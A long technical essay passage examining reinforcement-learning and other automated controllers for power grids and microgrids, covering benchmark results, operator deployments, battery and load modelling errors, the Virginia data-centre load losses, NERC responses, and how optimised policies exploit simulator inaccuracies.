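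The usual remedy is redispatch, which here means paying wind farms to produce 30 MW less and power stations near the city to produce 30 MW more. Alternatively, the operator can change the connections inside a substation so that power on the first route passes through an extra stretch of line. If that raises the first route's reactance to 16 ohms, the route carries 167 MW and the second carries 133 MW. Both are within their limits, and no generator has changed its output.

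Han, Xu and Hill (2026), in *Power Grid Topology Control*, call switching highly economical because it uses circuit breakers that grids already have. Breakers can often withstand tens of thousands of operations, but a controller that operated the same one every five minutes would reach 20,000 in 69 days. Engineers still debate how often equipment can switch safely.

Grid operators already reconfigure the network by hand. *Network Topology Optimisation*, a late-2025 survey of the practice by Britain's system operator, NESO, describes the usual method as one switching action, rarely two, that staff have identified in advance. Considering two or three actions at a time could save Britain up to £75 million a year, or 3% of what it spends on balancing the grid.

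Searching more widely is difficult because the options multiply. In the standard test grids, each substation has two busbars, the conductors that join its equipment, and every line, generator and load can connect to either one. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, give the number of possible reconfigurations as

$$N=2^{\,N_{\text{lines}}+N_g+N_l-1}-2^{\,N_g+N_l}-1$$

for a substation with $N_{\text{lines}}$ lines, $N_g$ generators and $N_l$ loads. With four lines, two generators and one load, there are $2^7=128$ ways to connect the seven elements. Swapping the two busbars changes nothing, which leaves 64. The subtracted terms mainly remove arrangements that would strand a generator or load on a busbar without a line, and 55 remain. In the larger test grids, a single substation can have more than 65,000.

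### Grid2Op and the competitions

Most research on learned switching uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator built by RTE, the French transmission operator. At each five-minute step, the policy receives the loading of each line, the output of each generator, the demand of each load and the connections at each substation. It can then switch a line, change how equipment is connected at a substation or adjust generators. The simulator computes the resulting flows and disconnects any line that stays overloaded for more than two steps. The run ends if demand goes unmet or part of the grid is cut off.

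The "Learning to Run a Power Network" competitions, held between 2019 and 2023, were based on RTE's simulator. The early winners' controllers did nothing until a line came close to its limit, then simulated a few promising actions before choosing one, and these ideas became standard. The 2022 winner used tree search, and the leading entries in 2023 combined PPO with hand-written rules. Expert systems without reinforcement learning also took several top-three places.

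In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) returned to the 14-substation grid of the first competition. They adapted AlphaZero, a method developed for chess and Go that looks ahead by simulating sequences of moves. The grid has 203 distinct actions, which allow about 8.4 million sequences of three, and the controller explores only a small selection of them.

Each test run lasted up to four weeks, or 8,064 steps. With no control actions, the grid ran for 10.5% of that time on average. With PPO, it ran for 20.7% when the controller could only adjust generators and 40.3% when it could switch. A PPO controller with added rules reached 91.8%, and the AlphaZero version reached 98.4%. The AlphaZero version used the simplest of the six rewards tested, which recorded only whether the grid was still running.

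That score is impressive for the benchmark but poor for a real grid. If the failed runs ended halfway through on average, about one four-week run in 32 ended in a blackout. The score is also an average of the peak scores from four training runs, which makes the method look better. The controller looks ahead using the same simulator that scores it, so its model of the lines is never wrong.

### RL2Grid

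Marchesini and colleagues built RL2Grid with staff from RTE and other grid operators to give researchers a common set of tasks. A controller's score is the share of a month for which the grid stays up. The table shows PPO's results on the easiest switching level, which offers 50 actions. The idle rule makes the controller do nothing while every line is below 95% of its limit. During those periods, the recovery rule returns the grid to its original layout, one substation at a time.

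| Test grid | PPO alone | With idle rule | With recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, maintenance | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations, maintenance and random line failures | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, maintenance | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, maintenance, random line failures and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Two simple rules nearly solved the smallest grid, but on the larger ones no algorithm scored above 0.29, or about nine days. The algorithms were off-the-shelf and limited to 48 hours of computing time, so more specialised methods could do better. Real transmission networks are larger still, with hundreds or thousands of busbars.

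Marchesini and colleagues also trained a version of PPO with explicit safety limits on overloads and lost load. It controlled even the 14-substation grid poorly, and it broke the overload limits more severely than the versions trained without those limits.

The benchmark also simplifies real operation. Its demand and generation data are synthetic, and its switches are more flexible than real ones, because operators cannot connect every piece of equipment to every busbar. Operators also plan for the loss of any single component, while the benchmark disconnects lines at random.

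### A hierarchical controller with a safety check

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) reports much better results on unfamiliar grids. A learned policy proposes either disconnecting one line or doing nothing. A safety layer simulates the proposal one step ahead and replaces it with doing nothing if any line would exceed 98% of its limit. Malik trained the policy only on the 14-substation grid. Runs lasted at most 200 steps, just under 17 hours.

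In one test, a line failed at the start of each run on the training grid. Over 20 runs, an ordinary PPO policy lasted 50 steps on average. Adding the safety layer raised that to 158, and the full hierarchical system lasted all 200. In the full system, the safety layer intervened only about once every four runs. Malik did not test the hierarchy without the safety layer in this setting, so the experiment cannot separate the contributions of the two.

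Even with the safety layer, which was there to prevent overloads, the ordinary policy's most heavily loaded line reached 114% of its limit on average. This is likely because the layer's fallback is to do nothing, which can leave a line overloaded after another line fails.

Malik then moved the controller to other grids without retraining. On one it averaged 190 of the 200 steps. On the largest, from the 2021 competition, it survived every run, but so did everything else:

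| Controller on the largest grid | Steps survived | Average peak line loading |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 200 | 88% |
| Safety layer without a learned hierarchy | 200 | 91% |
| Hierarchy without safety layer | 200 | 98% |
| Hierarchy with safety layer | 200 | 87% |

The paper concludes that ordinary policies are brittle and that its architecture explains the successful transfer. The figures for the largest grid don't support this, because the full system beat the ordinary policy there by only one percentage point of line loading. The test was probably too easy or too short to distinguish the controllers. The grid's size is also uncertain. Malik reports 118 buses, but the 59 lines and 37 loads match RL2Grid's 36-substation grid.

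### Voltage control

On a local line with resistance $R$ and reactance $X$, feeding in active power $P$ and reactive power $Q$ at the far end changes the voltage there by approximately

$$\Delta V\approx\frac{RP+XQ}{V}$$

A 5 MW solar farm on a 20 kV line with a resistance of 4 ohms and a reactance of 3 ohms raises the voltage by about 1,000 volts, or 5%. If its inverters also absorb 2 Mvar of reactive power, the rise shrinks to 700 volts.

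Most voltage-control equipment follows local rules. A power station's regulator adjusts the station's reactive power within about a second. Transformers change their voltage ratio in steps, typically after a delay of tens of seconds. An inverter can absorb more reactive power as the voltage at its terminals rises. Control centres coordinate the settings over minutes, often using optimisation based on a network model.

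A learned controller would use measurements of voltages and power flows from many places to adjust all these devices together. The 2022 review by Chen and colleagues covers voltage control as one of its three applications. But a policy trained in simulation depends on the simulator's values for $R$ and $X$. If the real reactance in the example is 2 ohms, absorbing 2 Mvar lowers the voltage by 200 volts instead of 300.

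The switching results of 2025 and 2026 provide little evidence about voltage. Malik's safety layer checks only line loading, and Zetto and colleagues found that their controller learned fastest when line loads were its only input. Grid2Op's five-minute steps are also too long to capture a fast voltage collapse. In the Iberian blackout, for example, the chain of disconnections took less than half a minute.

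Tools in use at grid operators have a similar gap. NESO found that most of these tools rely on a simplified calculation that is fast enough for line overloads but inaccurate for voltage when the network is under stress. None of the tools it surveyed could handle overloads, voltage and stability together automatically, accurately and at scale.

### Emergency load shedding

A short circuit pulls down the voltage around it until protective equipment disconnects the faulty line. The voltage should then recover, but on a hot day it may not, because air-conditioner motors can stall during the dip and draw so much current that they hold the voltage down. If the voltage stays low, more equipment may trip and the problem can spread. One planning criterion used in the United States requires voltage to return to 80% of normal within 0.33 seconds, 90% within 0.5 seconds and 95% within 1.5 seconds.

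The traditional defence against low voltage after a fault is a relay that disconnects a fixed block of customers when the voltage stays below a threshold for a set time. Engineers choose the settings in advance, so the same relay may cut off too many customers after a mild fault and too few after a severe one. An optimiser could tailor the response, but it would have to simulate the grid's motors and generators repeatedly within a second, which is very difficult for a large grid. A trained policy avoids this because the simulations are run beforehand, during training. It reads recent voltages at several substations and decides, several times a second, how much load to cut at each.

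Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues developed a method of this kind at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, described in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems* (2021). Ordinary reinforcement learning usually gives no safety guarantee, so they designed the training to make voltage recovery safer. In simulations of the IEEE 39-bus network, a standard model with ten generators, the controller also adapted to faults that had not occurred in training.

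This is a useful test of generalisation, but only to new faults in the same simulated network. If the real load contains far more air conditioners than the model assumes, the grid will respond to every fault differently than it did in training. Load shedding would also be the wrong response to an overvoltage collapse like the Iberian one.

### What has run on live grids

Grid operators' own accounts describe much more cautious systems than the simulated controllers in papers. These accounts are better evidence of what control rooms use, because a simulation study doesn't show that a controller has been deployed.

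Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission operator, has gone furthest towards automation. Its Optimizer Autopilot forecasts imbalances between supply and demand, chooses which reserve power to buy and activates it without waiting for approval. Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* dates its introduction to January–May 2025. An earlier version only gave advice, and operators used it so little that Swissgrid brought in interns to help them. Staff still review the automatic decisions regularly. According to Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot*, the system uses slower reserves first and saves the fast automatic ones for critical situations. Swissgrid calls it artificial intelligence but does not describe it as reinforcement learning.

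RTE, the operator that created Grid2Op, also runs an automatic controller on parts of its 63 and 90 kV network. RTE chose model predictive control for it rather than a learned policy. *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)* (Parisot, 2025) describes the controller as a closed-loop system that manages areas of about ten substations within seconds. Separate protective equipment remains in place as a last resort.

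TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, uses a tool called GridOptions to advise its operators on the next day's switching at nine substations. The tool calculates the flows for every permitted layout and searches the results for good schedules, without reinforcement learning (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, *GridOptions Tool*, 2024). Its suggestions often cut the load on congested lines by 10–20%. Unfamiliar suggestions every day would have overwhelmed the operators, so the first version offered a fixed shortlist, which the team updates about once a month.

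*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) later evaluated GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it. They found it easy to use and reported moderate trust in it. The study did not include cases in which the tool gave poor advice, so it does not show whether operators would notice.

AI4REALNET, a European research project whose partners include RTE and TenneT, has brought reinforcement learning closest to a control room. *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026) presents the project's open-source platform, which connects learned controllers on Grid2Op to a screen where operators can accept or ignore the controllers' suggestions. One component is designed to predict when the controller is about to fail. In February 2026 the project was planning to combine the components on a computer at RTE that April. This test installation does not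 control the French grid.

NESO's survey found a similar pattern across more operators. Thirteen had switching tools at least partly in use, mostly for planning, and support staff ran the software and passed on its advice. No operator had fully built one into its control systems, and NESO judged the procedures for managing reinforcement learning to be at a very early stage. The survey did not reach every operator, so it cannot rule out a learned controller in service elsewhere, for example at State Grid of China.

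### What happens when many operators use AI

The controllers described so far each work alone, but a real grid has many companies making decisions at once. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, explores what might happen as more of these companies adopt AI.

The model is a game with two kinds of player. Generator operators choose how much power to produce, and aggregators choose how much to consume on behalf of groups of customers. Every player pays a penalty when total production and consumption differ. At each step the program picks one player at random to reconsider its choice, unless a simulated communication fault has cut that player off. The player selects option $a$ with a probability proportional to $\exp(T\,u(a))$, where $u$ is the player's payoff and $T$ controls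 how strongly it favours the best option, so bad choices are unlikely but possible.

None of the players uses a trained policy. The "AI-enabled" players instead have an advantage over the others, and the researchers tested four advantages separately: considering every possible output instead of only those near the current one, making decisions more often, losing communication less often, and picking the best option more reliably. For each advantage, they ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps at several levels of adoption, from one AI-enabled player of each kind to twelve.

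Problems arose only when players had the wider choice of outputs. With a few AI-enabled players, total welfare climbed slowly to its highest level and stayed there. As their number increased, welfare climbed faster, but more runs later dropped to a much lower level and tended to stay there. A player that can jump by 200 MW may leave a gap that no single player can close, whereas one limited to 5 MW changes can make only small mistakes, which the next player can correct.

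The result therefore concerns large, uncoordinated moves more than AI. Some runs also collapsed in the researchers' version of the original game, where every player could choose any output and none had an AI advantage. RAND's summary for general readers refers to simulations of "a working power grid", but the model has no lines that can overload and no cascading failures.

The researchers recommend human oversight and limits on what AI systems may do. They tested one such limit by restricting the AI-enabled players to outputs near their current one. The runs became stable but settled at lower welfare than the runs with only a few AI-enabled players did.

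## How battery and load models go wrong

When the wind drops in an islanded microgrid, the battery carries the load until a generator is ready. It can do so for

$$T=60\,\frac{\eta\,C\,(s-s_{\min})}{P}$$

minutes, where $C$ is the battery's capacity in kWh, $s$ its state of charge, $s_{\min}$ the charge at which it stops delivering, $\eta$ its discharge efficiency and $P$ the load in kW. Any of the five numbers can be wrong. MPC uses them explicitly. A learned policy never calculates $T$, but its simulator drains the battery by the same arithmetic, so the policy picks up habits that suit the simulator's numbers.

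Many simulators hold $\eta$, $C$ and $s_{\min}$ constant and read the load $P$ from a file of past demand. In practice, $\eta$, $C$ and $s_{\min}$ change with temperature, age and power, and the load can react to the state of the network.

### Efficiency

*Decision-Focused Learning for Optimal Battery Scheduling Under Load and Photovoltaic Power Uncertainty* (Saleptsis, Mussetta and colleagues, 2026) uses a common type of model for the battery of an experimental microgrid in Milan. The model assumes one efficiency for charging, one for discharging, constant power limits and a flat wear cost per kilowatt-hour discharged. These choices keep the scheduling problem linear, which makes it quick to solve.

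Real losses are not proportional to power. The electronics and cooling draw a roughly fixed amount however little the battery delivers, while the loss in the cells' internal resistance grows with the square of the current. Suppose a 500 kWh battery delivering $P$ kW loses $3+P^2/5000$ kW:

| Output | Loss | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kW | 3.0 kW | 77% |
| 120 kW | 5.9 kW | 95% |
| 250 kW | 15.5 kW | 94% |
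| 250 kW in the cold, with doubled resistance | 28.0 kW | 90% |

An engineer who tests this battery at 120 kW will enter an efficiency of 95% in the model. If the dispatcher then uses the battery to supply 10 kW for ten hours overnight, the model subtracts 105 kWh, but the real battery loses 130 kWh. The 25 kWh difference is 5% of the battery's capacity. The policy has no reason to avoid such slow discharges, because its simulator leaves out the extra loss. A wrong efficiency affects MPC and learned policies differently, which matters when comparing the two.

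### Capacity fade and the charge gauge

Batteries lose capacity with use and with time. Salaorni and colleagues, whose battery simulation includes ageing, put the usual end of life at 60–80% of the original capacity, depending on the application. A battery sold as 500 kWh may hold only 300–400 kWh by the time its owner replaces it. A policy trained on the original capacity would be dispatching a battery that stores less each year.

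Fade also distorts the state-of-charge reading. No sensor measures charge directly, so the battery's electronics start from a known level and add up the current:

$$s_t=s_1+\sum_{h=2}^{t}\frac{i_h\,\Delta\tau}{C_h}$$

Here $i_h$ is the current during interval $h$, $\Delta\tau$ is the length of the interval and $C_h$ is the capacity in ampere-hours. If the software still divides by the original capacity after the battery has faded, the reading falls too slowly during discharge. For example, if a battery has faded from 500 to 425 kWh and discharges 300 kWh from full, the gauge reads 40% when the true charge is 29%.

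Small errors in the current sensor also add up in the state-of-charge estimate. At 800 volts, a 500 kWh battery holds 625 ampere-hours and draws about 310 amperes at 250 kW. A sensor that is off by one ampere, about 0.3% of that current, shifts the estimate by 3.8 percentage points a day.

Engineers correct this drift by comparing the reading with the cells' resting voltage, which rises with charge. The method works poorly for lithium iron phosphate cells, which are common in stationary storage because they are durable and relatively unlikely to catch fire. Between about 30% and 90% charge, their resting voltage rises by only about 50 millivolts, or 0.8 millivolts per percentage point, so a voltmeter error of 5 millivolts shifts the charge estimate by about six points. The resting voltage also depends on whether the cell was last charging or discharging, which can add an error at least as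 large.

The battery's voltage curve is steep near full and near empty, so the gauge can correct its charge reading there. A policy that avoids both ends to reduce wear may keep the battery on the flat part of the curve for weeks while the reading drifts. In the simulators described earlier, the policy receives the exact charge at every step, so training doesn't reward it for occasionally filling the battery just to reset the gauge.

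### Power limits and cut-offs

A battery's protection disconnects it when any cell's voltage falls too low. The voltage under load is the resting voltage minus the drop across the internal resistance, so when the battery cuts off depends on the power it is delivering as well as its charge.

Suppose a battery disconnects when its voltage falls to 2.8 volts per cell, and its resting voltage is 3.0 volts per cell at 5% charge and 3.2 volts at 15%. On a mild evening, the load lowers the voltage by 0.2 volts, and the battery runs until 5%. On a cold evening, the battery's resistance has doubled, so the same load lowers the voltage by 0.4 volts and the battery disconnects at 15%. At half the power, it could still run down to about 5%. A model with a fixed minimum charge cannot represent this dependence on temperature and load.

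Even the relatively detailed model of Salaorni and colleagues has constant limits on charging and discharging power, so the simulated battery can deliver full power until it is almost at its minimum charge. Manufacturers often taper the power well before that point, and sometimes don't document where the taper begins. An experiment in a real house, covered with the other tests on real equipment, ran into undocumented cut-offs of this kind.

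A battery may also accept less charging power than its rating. Near full charge, the charger has to reduce the current to keep the cells below their maximum voltage, so a battery rated at 250 kW might accept only 50 kW. Charging lithium-ion cells below freezing can damage them, so many protection systems block it. If an islanded microgrid relies on the battery to absorb surplus wind power, its controller must then reduce the wind turbine's output within moments, or the frequency rises.

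### Wear

Errors in a wear model take years to affect safety. A flat cost per kilowatt-hour, like the one Saleptsis and colleagues use, assumes that a shallow discharge on a mild day causes as much wear per kilowatt-hour as a deep one in the heat. More elaborate models also have gaps. Salaorni and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found one model that based battery aging on temperature alone, ignoring depth of discharge, charge level and current, and another that assumed a constant outside temperature.

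Suppose the model charges 4 cents per kilowatt-hour for battery wear, but a deep discharge on a hot day really costs 12. If the evening price is 10 cents above the night price, the simulator shows a profit of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, but the owner loses 2. The policy will make this trade as often as it can, and the extra wear may cause a 500 kWh battery to lose 4% of its original capacity a year instead of the expected 2%. After five years it holds 400 kWh instead of 450, and every reserve calculated from the expected figure is too small.

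### Forecast errors

A dispatcher must commit its machines before it knows the load. Salaorni and colleagues estimate the current step's demand from the previous step's, and consider this accurate enough. That may well be true for a microgrid connected to the main grid, because the main grid makes up the difference between estimated and actual demand.

This kind of estimate always lags, however, so it is too low whenever demand is rising. If a village's load climbs from 200 to 400 kW over an evening, the hourly estimates fall short by 200 kWh in total. A battery that covered the whole shortfall in the simulated village would lose about 30% of its charge. A policy can partly compensate if it also receives the time of day.

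The direction of an error can matter more than its size. In the study by Saleptsis and colleagues, the controller commits the battery's schedule a day ahead. On the day, it can only change how much it trades with the grid, discard solar power or cut off load. Suppose the grid connection can supply at most 100 kW and the forecast load is 150 kW, so the battery is scheduled to deliver 50 kW. If the load turns out to be 130 kW, the microgrid buys 20 kW less from the grid, but if it is 170 kW, the controller has to cut off 20 kW of load.

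The researchers therefore trained their load and solar forecasters to minimise the final operating cost instead of the forecast error. The load was especially hard to predict because it included electric vehicle charging. Compared with forecasters trained for accuracy, theirs had larger errors but cut costs by 3.78% under normal grid conditions and by 30.60% when the grid connection was constrained. They also nearly eliminated load shedding. The larger saving with a constrained connection suggests that the method could help even more in an islanded microgrid, though the study did not test one. The forecasters learn how cautious to be from past errors, so they offer less protection when load patterns change.

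### Ramps faster than any on record

Engineers often plan for the fastest change in load that they have on record, as Nekoei and colleagues did for their safety layer.

A record is a weak bound when it covers a short period. If conditions stay the same and the years are independent, the fastest ramp in $n+1$ years is equally likely to fall in any of them. The chance that next year beats a record from the previous $n$ years is therefore

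$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

With one year of data, the chance that the next year will bring a faster load change than any on record is 50%. With ten years of data, it is 9%. The new record may be only slightly faster than the old one, but these figures are optimistic because they assume that nobody connects new equipment.

New loads can change much faster than old ones. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets grid reliability standards in the United States and Canada, published a voluntary guideline, *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads*. It warns that some large loads can ramp by hundreds of megawatts in seconds, and that operators may find their demand hard to predict even minutes ahead. It adds that the traditional sequence of scheduling power stations in advance, adjusting them at intervals and leaving the rest to automatic frequency control may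 no longer be adequate.

Load models can miss the rapid power swings of computers that train AI models, where thousands of processors start and stop together. If the load cycles between 0.1 and 2 times a second, it can set off oscillations across a wide area of the grid. Most simulators used to train dispatch policies cannot represent this cycling. For example, a load that switches between 100 and 300 MW every five seconds appears as a constant 200 MW in a simulator with five-minute steps.

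Some of these sites are islanded microgrids. Benson and Surbella, in *The Power Problem Behind AI*, describe new training centres that run on their own gas turbines, where the swings fatigue the turbines. Their article promotes battery storage and control software as the remedy, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than that the remedy works.

### Changes in what people connect

A policy trained on last year's demand is fitted to the equipment in use that year. Suppose 50 households in a cold village then replace oil heating with heat pumps that each draw 3 kW on the coldest nights. The village's peak rises from 540 to 690 kW. In the emergency described at the start, the battery now has to supply 250 kW instead of 100 kW. The emergency reserve lasts a little under eight minutes instead of 19, which is slightly less than the eight minutes the second generator needs.

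The timing of demand changes as well. Heat pumps make the load depend on outdoor temperature, which wasn't useful to the policy in the old data. They also draw the most power in cold weather, when the battery performs worst. Electric vehicles add load when people get home, and ten cars charging at 7 kW each add 70 kW within perhaps half an hour.

On large grids, data centres account for most of the change in load. The Vanguard USA's *FERC tells NRC of 224 GW demand jump led by data centers* (2026) reports NERC's latest forecast that summer peak demand in the United States will grow by 224 GW in ten years, mostly because of data centres. That is almost 70% more growth than in the previous forecast. For PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and much of the eastern United States, data centres account for 30 of the 32 GW of growth forecast between 2024 and 2030, according to The Vanguard USA's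 *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026).

A load's behavior can change substantially while its grid connection stays the same. NERC has asked planners to repeat their studies when an owner converts a cryptocurrency mine or data warehouse to AI training. The building's maximum demand might not change, but a model fitted to the old use would no longer describe its ramps.

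### The Virginia load loss

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on a 230 kV line in Virginia and caused a permanent short circuit. Automatic switches disconnected the line, then tried three times from each end to reconnect it, in case the fault had cleared. Each attempt fed the short circuit again. In the affected area the voltage fell to 25–40% of normal six times in 82 seconds, for 42 to 66 milliseconds each time.

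NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025, describes an incident in which demand fell by about 1,500 MW even though the protection worked as designed. It found that all of the lost demand came from data centres. Their own controls had moved them to backup power, and no utility equipment had disconnected them.

NERC's discussions with the owners revealed three main types of behaviour. Battery-backed systems usually take over during a dip and return the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Systems with a flywheel and a diesel engine also take over at once, but typically stay off the grid until someone switches them back by hand. In the third type, the system counts voltage dips. After three dips within a minute, a typical setting, the data centre moves to backup power until staff reconnect it.

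About 1,260 MW of load left the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours. Most of the loss therefore came from an interaction between two automatic systems, the utility's reconnection attempts and the data centres' counters, each of which was reasonable by itself.

A planner could easily have missed this even with a careful simulation. Most load models calculate demand from the present voltage, $P=f(V_t)$, sometimes with a delay, so a simulated data centre would respond to the third dip as it did to the first. To reproduce the event, a model must also track the number of recent dips, and the test must include several in a row. No choice of parameters in the ordinary model would have done this, so this was unmodelled uncertainty as defined earlier.

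The grid coped well. The frequency rose to 60.047 Hz, about a tenth of the way from the normal 60 Hz to the 60.5 Hz at which generators in the eastern grid may begin to disconnect. The voltage reached 7% above normal, and operators switched off equipment that was supporting it. A similar loss of about 1,500 MW occurred on 17 February 2025.

A much larger loss of load occurred on 22 July 2026. PJM reports that a mechanical failure took a 230 kV line in northern Virginia out of service, and 2,970 MW of data-centre load disconnected from the grid. This raised the voltage, which caused a second wave of 1,099 MW to disconnect. (The two waves add up to more than PJM's total of about 3,800 MW.) Total demand in PJM's region fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, and operators needed nine minutes to bring the imbalance back within limits. The second wave resembles the Iberian blackout, except that in Spain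 the high voltage disconnected generation rather than load.

Similar behaviour could be more serious in a microgrid, where a single customer may be a large share of the load. If a small data hall drawing 100 kW disconnected from a microgrid running on the 400 kVA diesel generator described earlier, the frequency would start to rise at about 10 Hz per second, according to the swing equation.

A learned controller could make such an event worse. Suppose a load-shedding policy has learned that customers stay connected during a voltage dip, and it responds to a severe dip by cutting off 500 MW. If the data centres drop 1,500 MW at the same time, the grid has a surplus of 2,000 MW and its voltage is about to rise too high. In the simulators used for switching and dispatch, demand follows a prepared series and does not react to voltage, so a policy trained there would never encounter this problem.

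### What NERC now asks for

NERC (2026) reviewed these disturbances and acknowledged that existing planning studies had not predicted the load losses. It then issued a formal alert on 4 May 2026. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) sets out seven actions, most of which concern models and data.

Planners should model computers separately from cooling equipment, and collect each site's ramp rates, protection settings and rules for reconnecting. Utilities should check the model against the facility as built, test the site where possible with the voltage 10% above and below normal, and install recorders that capture what the site does in a disturbance. Grid companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but NERC cannot penalise them for failing to take these steps.

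The May guideline suggests comparing recorded behaviour with the model after each event, then adjusting the model. It also asks operators to prepare for the largest load they could lose at once, much as they already do for their largest generator. Operators also need to plan for the load's return, because if they shut down power stations to match the lower demand, they may be short of generation when the data centres come back.

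In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the national regulator, ordered NERC to submit its first binding standards for large computing loads, such as data centers, by the end of the year. NERC expects to revise more standards in 2027 (FERC, 2026). Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the standards that passed NERC's final ballot in October would cover sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more. According to PJM, this first phase will not require sites to stay connected through a voltage dip. In November, PJM (2026) proposed such a requirement for its own region. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC submitted a proposal to FERC the same month.

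A village microgrid is about a hundredth the size of the 50 MW threshold, so its operator can't rely on these standards and will have to find out how the local loads behave.

### A blackout from five modest errors

An islanded community has a 500 kWh battery whose gauge reads 30%. The controller's model uses a minimum charge of 10%, a discharge efficiency of 0.95 and a load of 200 kW. The usable energy is 20% of 500 kWh, or 100 kWh, of which 95 kWh reaches customers, enough for 28.5 minutes. The controller starts the generator now. The generator needs 15 minutes to start and warm up, so the controller appears to have almost twice the time it needs.

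The real battery has aged to 425 kWh. Its true charge is 25%, it disconnects at 12%, and its efficiency is 0.92. The usable energy is therefore 13% of 425 kWh, or about 55 kWh, of which about 51 kWh reaches customers. With a load of 230 kW, the battery lasts just over 13 minutes.

| Quantity | In the model | In reality | Battery life with this error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 500 kWh | 425 kWh | 24.2 minutes |
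| State of charge | 30% | 25% | 21.4 minutes |
| Cut-off | 10% | 12% | 25.7 minutes |
| Efficiency | 0.95 | 0.92 | 27.6 minutes |
| Load | 200 kW | 230 kW | 24.8 minutes |
| All five | | | 13.3 minutes |

No single error comes close to causing a blackout, and no combination of two or three causes one. The four errors other than efficiency do cause one together, because the battery lasts only 13.7 minutes. Correcting any one of those four would have prevented it, in some cases with only about 15 seconds to spare. An engineer who tested the errors one at a time would conclude that the plan was safe.

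The errors multiply. The real battery life is the model's figure times 0.85 for capacity, 0.65 for the charge window, 0.97 for efficiency and 0.87 for load, which leaves 47%. The charge window causes the largest loss because it is a small difference between two larger numbers, the state of charge and the cut-off. The model assumed a window of 20 percentage points, so a five-point error in the state of charge and a two-point error in the cut-off together remove 35% of the usable energy. On a full battery, the same errors would remove only 8%.

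Cold weather makes the four decisive errors more likely to occur together, because it raises the cell resistance, reduces the available capacity, makes the battery disconnect earlier and increases the heating load. Suppose each error occurs on 8% of evenings. If the errors were independent, all four would coincide about once in 67 years. If they occur only on the coldest tenth of evenings, and each has an independent 80% chance on those evenings, all four coincide on about 15 evenings a year.

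The simulator would also understate the damage. The battery falls short by 1 minute and 44 seconds, during which the load would have used 6.7 kWh. At python-microgrid's default price for lost load, that costs 67 dollars. But in a real microgrid where the battery is the only source running, the whole network loses power when the battery disconnects. Staff then have to restart the network from the generator, and many fridges and heaters will draw power at once when the supply returns.

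### Why optimised policies exploit the simulator

The controller in the example started its generator at 30%. A policy trained to save fuel would wait longer, because 30% is earlier than necessary in its simulator. The simulated battery lasts exactly 15 minutes from a reading of 20.5%, so if the simulation has no random variation, the optimal policy waits until then. The real battery would last less than four minutes from that reading.

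A crude rule that starts the generator at 40% looks wasteful in the same simulator, because the battery would have almost 43 minutes left. In reality it has about 23 minutes, and the community keeps its power. If wind later recharges the battery, waiting until 20.5% saves about 28 litres of fuel, according to the formula for the simulated village's generators. Training rewards the policy for saving this fuel, and nothing in the simulator penalizes it for the risk of waiting.

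Optimisation tends to find errors like this. Suppose engineers compare 100 policies that all truly cost 1,000 dollars a day, and the simulator misjudges each one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 20 dollars. The policy that looks best will appear to cost about 950 dollars, and its advantage consists entirely of simulator error. More generally, if the simulated score $\hat J(\pi)$ of each policy is right on average, then

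$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\pi \hat J(\pi)\Big]\ \ge\ \max_\pi J(\pi)$$

where $J$ is the true score. The winner's simulated score is on average at least as good as the best true score available, and the winner itself usually does worse than that. Searching more policies makes the gap larger, and reinforcement learning searches an enormous number.

Training also favours actions that the simulator is too optimistic about, and the policy uses them as often as possible. If the simulator is too pessimistic about an action, the policy avoids it and the owner loses a little money. MPC has the same weakness because it also optimises over a model.

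Random variation in training gives some protection. A policy that waits until the last second will sometimes meet a simulated surge in demand and be penalised for lost load, so it learns to keep a margin. That margin is sized for the simulated surges, so it covers a faded battery only by luck. Domain randomisation over capacity and cut-off would help directly, but only if the designers thought to vary them.

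Salaorni and colleagues warn in *Gym4ReaL* that a policy that learns to do well in an idealised environment may not do well on the real task. They offer a more realistic set of simulators, which narrows the gap between simulation and the real task. This leaves fewer errors for a policy to exploit, but a policy can still exploit those that remain.

### Confidence outside the training data

A trained policy produces an action for any input, including inputs unlike anything in its training, and its output does not show when an action is a guess.

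Suppose a policy decides whether to leave the generator off, and training has given it a probability of doing so that depends on the forecast wind speed $v$ in metres per second:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(v-8)/2}}$$

The policy's probability is 73% at 10 m/s and 95% at 14 m/s, which is sensible because more wind means more power. It reaches 99.8% at 20 m/s, the upper limit of the winds in the training year. When a storm brings a forecast of 28 m/s, the probability rises to 99.995%. But wind turbines commonly shut down at about 25 m/s to protect themselves, so the village will get no wind power. The formula continues a trend that held in milder weather, so it gives the highest probability in the one situation where the policy is completely wrong.

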